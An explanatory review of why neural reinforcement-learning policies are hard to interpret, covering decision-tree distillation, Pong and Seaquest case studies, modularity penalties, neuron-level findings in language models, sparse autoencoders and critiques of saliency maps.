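# Why Neural Reinforcement Learning Policies Are Hard to Interpret, and How Far Hierarchy and Symbolic Rules Help

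## Reinforcement learning policies and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. This produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes.

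In most current work that function is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose coefficients, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Such networks play many video games very well, but inspecting their weights gives no readable reason why the agent moved left rather than right. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on this problem. The policies in these studies mostly play games or control simulated machines. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, an area that explanation research had left largely unexplored, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity* (2025).

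### The decision problem

The agent's task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real games need some adjustment to fit this model. For example, a single frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is travelling, so researchers commonly give the network the last four frames together.

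The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one play of the game, say), with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.86 to the return, and after 17 steps only 0.84, so the agent does better by hurrying. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing beyond the immediate reward would count at all. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

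$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \pi \,\right]$$

Here $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. The formula contains an expectation because both the environment and the policy may behave randomly. A policy can give either a single action for each state or a probability for every action.

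Many algorithms reach a policy indirectly, through the action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If we knew this function for the best policy, we could play perfectly by picking the action with the highest value in every state. Deep Q-networks, a common design, estimate it with a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs one number per action. The policy is to take the action with the largest number. These numbers are easy to inspect but don't help much in explaining the policy. Values of 0.8 for "up" and 0.7 for "down" estimate how much each move will earn, but they don't show why "up" should earn more.

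### Pong and Seaquest

Two games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, come up again and again in this research.

Pong is a simple version of table tennis. In the version that many researchers use, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left one. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past the agent's paddle. The best possible score is 21. The agent has six joystick inputs, but in practice they only move the paddle up, move it down or leave it where it is.

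Seaquest is a more demanding game, in which the player steers a submarine. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, the goal is to retrieve as many divers as possible while dodging and shooting sharks and enemy submarines. Touching anything other than a diver destroys the submarine. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and the player has to surface before it is gone, but surfacing with fewer than six divers aboard loses one of them. Points are the only reward. A shark or enemy submarine is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50, and both amounts rise as the game goes on. The player also gets a bonus for oxygen left over on surfacing. The joystick has 18 settings, which cover eight directions with or without firing, firing on the spot, and doing nothing.

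### Describing states and behaviour

The form a readable policy could take depends a good deal on its vocabulary. At the lowest level, a state is an image. One Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. No single number means anything by itself, because the same pixel may show water at one moment and a shark the next.

An object-centric state replaces the image with a list of the objects in it. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built software that extracts these lists from dozens of Atari games, recording each object's category, position, size and colour. Pong's list contains three moving objects (the ball and two paddles) and two score displays. For Seaquest, JAXAtari's *Seaquest Environment* documentation specifies slots for up to 12 sharks, 12 submarines, four divers and four enemy missiles. Each slot holds a position, a size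 and a marker for whether the object is present. Including the player's submarine, the oxygen level and a few counters, the state contains about 180 numbers.

A state with few inputs can still be hard to interpret. The console's working memory is only 128 bytes, fewer values than the Seaquest object list, and some researchers have trained agents on it directly. But Delfosse and colleagues point out that several games pack an object's orientation, its type and part of its position into one byte. A policy that takes those bytes as input is therefore about as hard to interpret as one that takes pixels.

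Relations are a level above objects. A short piece of code can compute relations such as "enemy close by", "diver to the left" and "oxygen low" from the object list by checking, for instance, whether a distance is below a threshold. A rule that uses these relations can be as short as "if oxygen is low, surface". But someone has to choose the relations and thresholds, and each step up from the pixels loses information. For example, OCAtari treats the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as background, so its object list leaves out the walls, which the player needs.

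Behaviour also has levels. A primitive action is the smallest action the environment accepts, such as "up and left while firing". In the standard version of Seaquest, each primitive action lasts four frames, roughly a fifteenth of a second. Informally, a skill is a sub-policy that can run for several steps. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml et al., 2026) divides Seaquest into three skills: fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing.

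A person watching the game would naturally describe the play in terms of skills. "It is going up because it's short of oxygen" is a better account of two seconds of play than a list of thirty joystick settings, but it is less complete because it leaves out how the submarine gets around the shark on the way up. Emunds and colleagues still use neural networks to carry out the skills, and they claim interpretability only for why the agent selects a skill and what training rewards it for.

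### Simulatability and decomposability

Researchers use the word "interpretable" loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and proposed some narrower notions, two of which are useful for policies.

A model is simulatable if a person can, in reasonable time, work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output. For a policy, this means working out by hand which action it takes in a given state. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a medical decision tree that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton had prediction models in mind and set reinforcement learning aside, but the definitions can also be applied to it. *Interpretable ML Under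 the Microscope* (2026) still uses them to sort models.

It is possible to have one without the other. Emunds and colleagues reprint a decision-tree policy for Pong, which chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. One test subtracts the ball's *horizontal* position from the paddle's *vertical* position and checks whether the result is at most −1.20. The subtraction is easy to do, but it is hard to say what the result means in the game. The opposite case would be a list of ten thousand rules in which every rule makes sense but nobody could find the one that applies.

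Lipton drew an awkward conclusion from cases of this sort, namely that trees and rules are not interpretable as such. A deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also saw that "how big is it?" has two answers for a tree, because a tree may have thousands of nodes while any one decision passes through only a dozen. So simulatability might refer to the whole model or only to the work behind one output. (Putting numbers on either, and finding out whether they track what people actually grasp, is a separate problem with its own proxies and user studies.)

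Policies pose a further difficulty, mostly absent from ordinary prediction models, because each action changes the next state. A person who can work out any single decision may still be unable to foresee what the agent will do over a whole game, because that also requires knowing the transition function, which isn't part of the policy. Saulières therefore classifies explanations by whether they explain a single action, a stretch of interaction or the whole policy.

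### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Some policies are built to be readable. Each is a small decision tree, a set of rules or a formula, so people can directly read the policy that chooses the actions. The alternative is to keep an opaque policy and explain it after training. One common form of explanation is an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the network's output.

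Distillation means training a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate a trained neural policy. The tree can then replace the network or just describe it. If it replaces the network, people who read the tree are reading the real policy. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is only a description, and it is wrong wherever the two disagree. Saulières classes both uses as interpretable policies, which is reasonable for a catalogue but hides a difference that matters a lot in practice.

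Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue strongly in *Interpretable Machine Learning* for building readable models from the start, because later explanations can mislead. One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica built an approximation in which race was an important variable, and inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself. That does not follow, and according to Rudin and colleagues the formula's actual dependence on race remains unclear. They also hold that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their evidence comes from prediction tasks, mainly on tables of data and images, so it leaves the question open for policies that must act many times a second.

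### Finding faults, correcting them and proving safety

An example from Pong shows why it is useful to understand a policy. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that work in visible stages, first extracting objects, then computing relations between them, and finally choosing an action with a distilled decision tree. When they read the tree for Pong, they saw that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle along with the ball after a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99, so the paddle is a good cue as long as the game doesn't change.

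Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue or behaviour that earns high return in training without doing what the designers intended. To confirm it, the team made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Their own agents and ordinary neural agents both dropped to about the level of random play. Before this test, scores had been high, and the ordinary agents' importance maps had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles.

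Agents trained on other Atari games have similar problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) simplified a range of these games and found that scores dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs, even though people would find the simplified versions easier. Some faults can be found without a readable policy. Emunds and colleagues observed that standard agents in Seaquest concentrate on shooting and neglect the divers, which a simple count of rescued divers is enough to show. No comparable count would have exposed the Pong agent's fault, because that agent was winning.

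Once the fault was known, Delfosse and colleagues easily corrected it by deleting the opponent from the list of objects available to the agent. The resulting agents could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. A network that works from pixels has no input labelled "opponent" to delete. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and anyone who read the original Pong tree would rightly have trusted it less.

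The most demanding reason to understand a policy is to prove things about it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues for formal verification because testing covers only the situations that the testers try. In formal verification, a solver either proves that a property holds or returns a counterexample. Typical properties are that a robot never collides with anything, that its behaviour stays acceptable under small disturbances in the input, or that it eventually completes its task.

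Small trees make such proofs easier. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a tree policy for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved that the policy is stable from every starting state within 0.03 of the balance point on each measured quantity. For their Pong tree, checking how much the input could change without altering the action took under 3 seconds, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for a tree from an older distillation method. Both trees achieved the maximum score of 21.

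In 2018 the authors knew of no way to prove stability for a neural policy except enumeration. Solvers that work directly on networks have since become a field of their own, so a policy no longer has to be readable for its properties to be proved. Researchers still use decision trees for verification, however. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of cooperating agents into trees, verified the trees, and then ran the original networks in simulation to check whether the verified properties carried over. They did, to within 0.6 percentage points. The proof covers only the trees, while the networks have good statistical evidence, which is weaker than a proof.

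## Why a trained policy network does not divide into readable parts

A neural policy is hard to interpret even when it has fewer than 1,500 parameters, few enough to print on one page. Larger networks are harder to interpret, but most of the difficulty is already present at this size.

### One pass through a small network

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents to reach a goal square on a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The policy takes in eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical distances from the agent to the goal and to each obstacle. It outputs a score for each of four moves (left, right, up and down). Two hidden layers of 32 units connect the inputs to the outputs. A unit, or neuron, is one small calculation whose result feeds the next layer.

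Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies all eight inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In the most common design, it passes the total on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The second layer does the same with the first layer's 32 results, and the output layer turns the second layer's results into four scores:

$$h = \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h' = \max(0,\, W_2 h + b_2), \qquad z = W_3 h' + b_3$$

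A last step converts the scores into probabilities, from which the agent draws its move:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}$$

The first layer has 8 × 32 = 256 weights and 32 biases, the second has 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights and 32 biases, and the output layer has 32 × 4 = 128 weights and 4 biases, for a total of 1,476 parameters. Working out one move by hand takes 1,408 multiplications, or nearly four hours at ten seconds each. Someone who did this would get the correct scores but still not know why "left" scored highest.

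The trouble is that everything connects to everything. The horizontal distance to the goal feeds all 32 units in the first layer, each of which feeds all 32 in the second, and each of those feeds the score for "up". So there are 1,024 routes from this one input to this one action, and 32,768 routes in the whole network. The effect of a small change in input $i$ on score $k$ is a sum over the routes between them:

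$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{l=1}^{32} \sum_{j=1}^{32} W_3^{kl}\, g'_l\, W_2^{lj}\, g_j\, W_1^{ji}$$

Here $g_j$ and $g'_l$ are 1 for units that are on in the current state and 0 for units that are off. Training starts from random weights and almost never makes any of them exactly zero, so any input can affect any action. The conversion to probabilities also links the actions, because a higher score for "left" makes "up" less likely even if the score for "up" stays the same. Different units are on in different states, so the routes that account for one move may not account for the next.

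### What return leaves open

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this mixing, because the return depends only on the moves the agent makes. Two sets of weights that give each move the same probability in every state get the same return, even if one keeps horizontal and vertical movement in separate halves of the network and the other spreads both over all 64 units.

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two kinds of Pong agent that share a design. In both, several layers of image filters turn the screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a layer of 64 units. Training adjusts the filters in ordinary agents, but in the other kind Norton set them at random and froze them. One ordinary agent and one frozen agent earned almost the same average score, 14.4 and 14.1, but the ordinary agent had all 64 units active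 and the frozen one had five. In both cases, switching off the active units dropped the score to −21, the worst possible. The comparison included only three agents of each kind, but that is enough to show that an agent's score is a poor guide to how its network divides up the work.

A network can also be hard to read when few of its units are active. Each of the five active units here combines 3,136 random image features, and their outputs feed into 54 active units in the next layer.

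Perception, goals and control also share weights. In the grid network, a single first-layer weight lies on 128 routes. If training adjusts that weight because the agent hit an obstacle, the adjustment also changes how the agent heads for the goal, and later updates compensate for this elsewhere. An engineer writing a controller by hand would normally separate obstacle detection from steering in order to test and replace each one, but the return includes no reward for this separation.

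### Reasons that lie in the future

Even a network with tidy parts could leave out the reason for an action. In its simplest form, the rule for adjusting a policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected return $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. Each action becomes more likely in proportion to what the agent earned afterwards. Soligo and colleagues and Norton all used a refinement of this rule, proximal policy optimisation.

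Suppose the goal is straight above the agent, but an obstacle is about to move into the way. Episodes in which the agent steps left tend to end at the goal, while those in which it steps up tend to end in a collision. After many episodes, the policy is likely to choose "left" in similar states. The collisions influenced the weights during training only through $G_t$. The trained policy only has to map those eight inputs to "left", so no unit has to represent the collision.

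Norton found that one three-unit Pong solution contained units that distinguished actions and units that tracked the agent's estimate of future return. A unit that tracks return can show that the agent expects to do well without showing which events it expects. A network may still represent future events where that helps it choose actions, and researchers have found planning inside agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Where a network doesn't represent the events that make a move good, people won't find the reason for the move by reading the weights, and have to look for it in the environment's transition function and the training history.

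### Several concepts in one unit

Researchers often find single units that respond to things that seem unrelated, and they call these units polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) repeated this example when it argued that neurons were the wrong thing to study.

The usual explanation has been superposition. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) defines this as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, and an activation is the number a neuron outputs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* plainly describes a toy network that represents five features with two neurons.

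The two neurons' activations can be drawn as the axes of a plane, with five arrows pointing outwards, 72 degrees apart, one for each concept. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows, and −0.81 along the two far arrows. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only concept 1. But if concepts 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19, so the same step removes them, while the absent concept 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62 and remains. The scheme therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together.

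The agent on the grid has a distance to the goal and to every obstacle at every step, so superposition would constantly garble these quantities. Its network also has less need to share units, since it has 64 hidden units for eight inputs, although it may need many combinations of those inputs. Superposition seems more plausible in a policy that works from images and must recognise many things that seldom appear together. Each unit in the grid network still mixes its inputs, but that is because it starts with a weight on every input and training does not reward dropping any.

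### Training a network to form modules

Soligo and colleagues tried to make training favour separate modules, and they looked for these modules in the network. A module is a group of units that does one identifiable job and depends little on the rest. A network is structurally modular if its connections are strong within groups and weak between them, and functionally modular if the groups do different jobs with some independence. A wiring diagram shows the structure, but testing for functional modularity requires an experiment.

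They used three tasks: the 4-by-4 grid with moving obstacles, a 3-by-3-by-2 version with movement along a third axis, and a 4-by-4 grid where the agent must go to the correct one of two keys. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate. All the policy networks had two hidden layers of 32 units.

The method puts each layer's units in a row and charges for long connections. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance between two connected units and $w_{ij}$ as the weight between them, the added penalty is

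$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

summed over all layers. Neighbouring rows are one unit of distance apart, so connections range in length from 1 for a unit directly opposite to about 1.41 for one at the far end of the row. With $d_s$ set to 0.95, as in the main experiments, a weight of size 1 costs 0.05 on the shortest connection and 0.38 on the longest. The logarithm also makes two weights of size 1 cost more than a single weight of size 2, which pushes training to do without small weights altogether. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much all this counts against return.

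A unit's place in its row is arbitrary at first, so a useful connection might be long by chance. The method therefore regularly takes the ten units with the most total weight in each layer, tries swapping each with every other unit in its row, and keeps the swap that lowers the penalty most. A unit keeps its connections when it moves, so a swap changes the penalty but not the policy. Inputs and actions can move too. During training, the inputs for horizontal distance lined up with the left and right actions, and those for vertical distance with up and down.

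The team gradually introduced the penalty between 20% and 30% of the way through the main training run. After 4 million frames, they deleted every weight below 1% of the largest in its layer, removed hidden units with very little total weight, and trained the remaining network for another 2 million frames without the penalty.

To find modules without relying on the eye, Soligo and colleagues needed a score. For a group of units $C$ they defined isolation as

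$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the total size of the weights inside the group and $W_{\text{ext}}$ the total size of those that cross its boundary. If the inside weights add up to 9 and the crossing weights to 1, isolation is 0.9. A whole division of the network gets the average over its groups, or zero if there is only one group.

The search begins with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in a network that are more connected internally than chance would produce. On neural networks it tends to split modules, because units connect only to the next layer and never within their own. The team therefore left the input units out at first, then assigned each one to the group it fed most strongly. They also ran the algorithm on correlations between the units' activations, which gives a second division based on what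 the units do. Finally, they merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of isolation and agreement between the two divisions. Compared with plain Louvain, the merging step improved isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% on average.

The modules that emerged in the example networks each handled movement along one axis. By the time they appeared, returns had fallen by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had 90.5%, 96.5% and 89% fewer parameters, respectively. A 90.5% reduction would leave about 140 parameters in the 1,476-parameter network described above.

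However, the diagrams became easier to read partly because the agent's behaviour changed. Under a strong penalty, the modules in the obstacle tasks became fully independent, but the networks also relied more and more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. Training with the penalty produced a different policy, so its modules don't explain how the original one worked. In the key task, at every strength of penalty, both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key. Each needs that information, so full separation would have made the task impossible.

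To test what the modules do, Soligo and colleagues then disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50 and watched 10,000 episodes. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional example and vertical moves by 95% in a key-task example. The modules separated less cleanly in a key-task network with a weaker penalty. Disabling one cut vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut horizontal moves by only 42%.

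Reversing the sign of a module's parameters did more damage than disabling it. In the three-dimensional network, reversal cut the average return by 73%, while disabling cut it by 36%. In the key-task network with the 95% result, vertical moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled, and with its signs reversed there were 103 failures for every success. This is strong evidence that the module determines the direction of movement along its axis rather than merely enabling movement. The interventions are crude, though, because a value of −50 is far from those the network normally contains, and the authors suggest that changing activations may work better.

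The tasks were also about as favourable as they could be. The grids have at most 18 squares, and the inputs are hand-coded coordinates, split by axis in the same way as the actions. A policy that works from pixels is not given a horizontal distance that could match the actions "left" and "right". When the team trained a small Pong policy on six numbers, a single module formed, because the paddle moves along only one axis. That policy could score a perfect 21 with 37 parameters, and its wiring showed the same reliance on the opponent's paddle that Delfosse and colleagues had found.

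Even when modules are perfectly isolated, the agent chooses an action by comparing all four output scores. In some key-task networks, one action's output lost all its connections, but the agent could still choose that action whenever the other three scores were low enough. Knowing that one module handles vertical movement therefore does not explain why the agent went up rather than left.

### Single units in language models and in policies

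Soligo and colleagues chose modules partly because they assumed that single neurons mean little in isolation. Several studies of language models challenged that assumption in late 2026.

In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata helped popularise superposition but now thinks researchers misread its classic examples. In Cammarata's view, the neuron for cats and cars detects a V-shaped outline. Cammarata also retrained an image model at different sizes, the largest 300 times the size of the smallest. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated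 ones.

Cammarata acknowledges that some of this depends on what counts as one job, and calls the argument a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The improvement is smaller but still large when both results come from the same model. In 2023, Cammarata's team could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

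*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a language model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

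So single units may be readable while the whole computation still involves a great many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's specialised "expert" neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person who understood each of those neurons would still have to work out what they do together.

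None of these models is a policy for a game or a robot, and the results are hard to apply to such policies because their outputs are different. Shone and Dunlap could translate a neuron's contribution into words because a language model outputs words. In the grid network, a second-layer unit contributes four numbers, which might push the policy towards "left" and away from "up". These numbers don't describe obstacles or goals, so researchers have to infer the unit's meaning from the states in which it is on.

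Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for meaning in the individual units of a network trained to land a simulated spacecraft. The network had eight inputs and three layers of 64 units. They divided each continuous input into four ranges, with cuts where the agent's estimate of future return changed most. Then, for each unit in the last hidden layer, they searched for the short logical formula that best matched the states in which the unit was on. They scored the match by dividing the number of states where the unit was on and the formula was true by the number where at least one of these held.

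One unit closely matched a simple condition, "left leg and right leg both touching the ground", at 0.984. Another matched its formula at 0.999, but that formula holds when the craft is high up, when it is moving fast to one side, or when its right leg is off the ground and it is either turning in one direction or drifting at moderate speed. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a "high-energy" state, but the label fits poorly because the moderate range includes zero sideways speed. A close match to such a broad formula may mean only that the unit is active for most of the flight.

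They also tested a unit associated with being to the right of the landing pad. When they moved the craft from right to left, the unit switched off and the agent changed from the left engine to the main one. But moving the craft changes the input to every unit, so this test doesn't isolate that unit's effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard, calling a neuron polysemantic only if interfering with its own activations affects behaviour linked to both concepts. By that standard, the landing study doesn't establish how many of its units mix concepts. Jiang and colleagues also found that wider networks matched their formulas less well, and they suggest that knowledge spreads over more units. Cammarata's narrower neurons in larger models suggest another possible cause, which is that four ranges per input are too coarse to describe what the units detect.

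To interpret larger policies, researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-describe a layer's activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training aims to reconstruct the activations accurately while limiting the number or strength of active features. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a game-playing agent and compares the resulting features with human concepts, such as the shape and bucket the agent selects. The autoencoder must also predict the agent's action scores, so that its features keep information relevant to behaviour.

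Two studies apply sparse autoencoders to robot policies that work from camera images and written instructions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) assumes that each coordinate of a layer mixes many quantities, and that a single quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several coordinates. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains its autoencoder on activations from 500 attempts at robot tasks to look for features linked to success or failure. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, and at most 64 are on at a time. A feature that reliably comes on before a failure would be useful as a warning, but it might be a by-product of the problem rather than its cause.

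Sparse autoencoders may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description of its computation as autoencoder features do. If policy networks are similar, researchers could study their units directly and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces. They would still have to work out why the action those units make more likely leads to a higher return.

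## What tests of trained policy networks reveal and miss

Researchers can also study a policy network by experiment, without first working out what its units represent. They can blur part of the screen and see whether the agent's action preferences shift, change the game and see how the score changes, or overwrite activations inside the network and see where the agent goes. These tests answer narrower questions than why the agent acted as it did, and some take far more work than others.

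### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, the importance maps mentioned earlier, highlight influential parts of the screen. Early versions used the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) found those maps hard to read, partly because a derivative can point towards changes in the image that would never occur in the game.

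Their alternative removes information from one small region at a time. To test the region around the pixel at $(i, j)$, they blend the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of it, $A(I_t)$:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The mask $M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, highest at the chosen point and fading with distance, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the ball is in that region, the blur smears it, and the network gets less exact information about its position. The network then processes both the original and the altered frame. The saliency of the region is half the squared distance between the two sets of action scores:

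$$S(t, i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert z(I_{1:t}) - z(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one altered. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction, so they made 256 altered copies of each 80-by-80 frame. They made a second map in the same way for the agent's estimate of future return.

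To check the method, the researchers built agents with a known fault. They encoded the move that a strong expert agent would most likely choose in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the difference was clear on the saliency maps.

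The maps also helped 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When they watched ordinary video, 11 students judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, compared with 18 when they saw the maps. Even with the maps, 13 students chose the other agent or couldn't tell.

Hint pixels are an easy case because the fault consists of particular pixels in a fixed place. The maps for Pong needed much more interpretation. The agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But before the shot, almost nothing stood out on the map except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded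 that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves.

This may be right, but the map is weak evidence for it. The agent's network has a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame. Information about the ball from earlier, unblurred frames could therefore still guide the paddle without showing up on the map. Maps of other Pong agents did highlight the ball, and those agents turned out to depend on the opponent's paddle.

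The formula can also mark a region as important when blurring it would not affect the agent's play, because adding the same amount to every action's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a blur raised all six of Pong's scores by 1, for example, the saliency would be 3, but the agent would play as before. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, raise a similar problem for agents that output action values, since each value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. They compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games, checking whether the maps depended on what the network had learned and how faithfully they reflected the agent's reasoning. The best method varied with the situation.

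### Checking the stories that people tell about maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined the conclusions researchers drew from saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they looked at, 11 used the maps as evidence about agents, and these made 46 claims in total. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support. Others were hard to test at all, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues couldn't see what observation would refute that.

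Atrey and colleagues proposed that researchers who base claims on saliency maps should state what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour this produces. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the map changes as the claim implies. Blurring is not enough, because it creates images that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can move a brick or an enemy and have the game redraw the screen. They tested one agent on Breakout and one on Amidar, a game in which the player must cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. They made three kinds of saliency map for each agent, including the blur-based kind.

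In Breakout, strong players often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. The tunnel was bright on the saliency maps, which seemed to confirm a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that claim were right, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be about as bright. But the tunnel became less salient when the team shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle also changed the pattern. The tunnel's salience therefore depended on its position on the screen.

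The Amidar maps often highlighted the displayed score as much as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its place in a familiar route. To test this, the team froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early, so the score did matter to its play. But the score's brightness on the maps stayed close to its original course. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps had correctly highlighted the score, but they were almost no help in predicting when the agent's use of it would go wrong.

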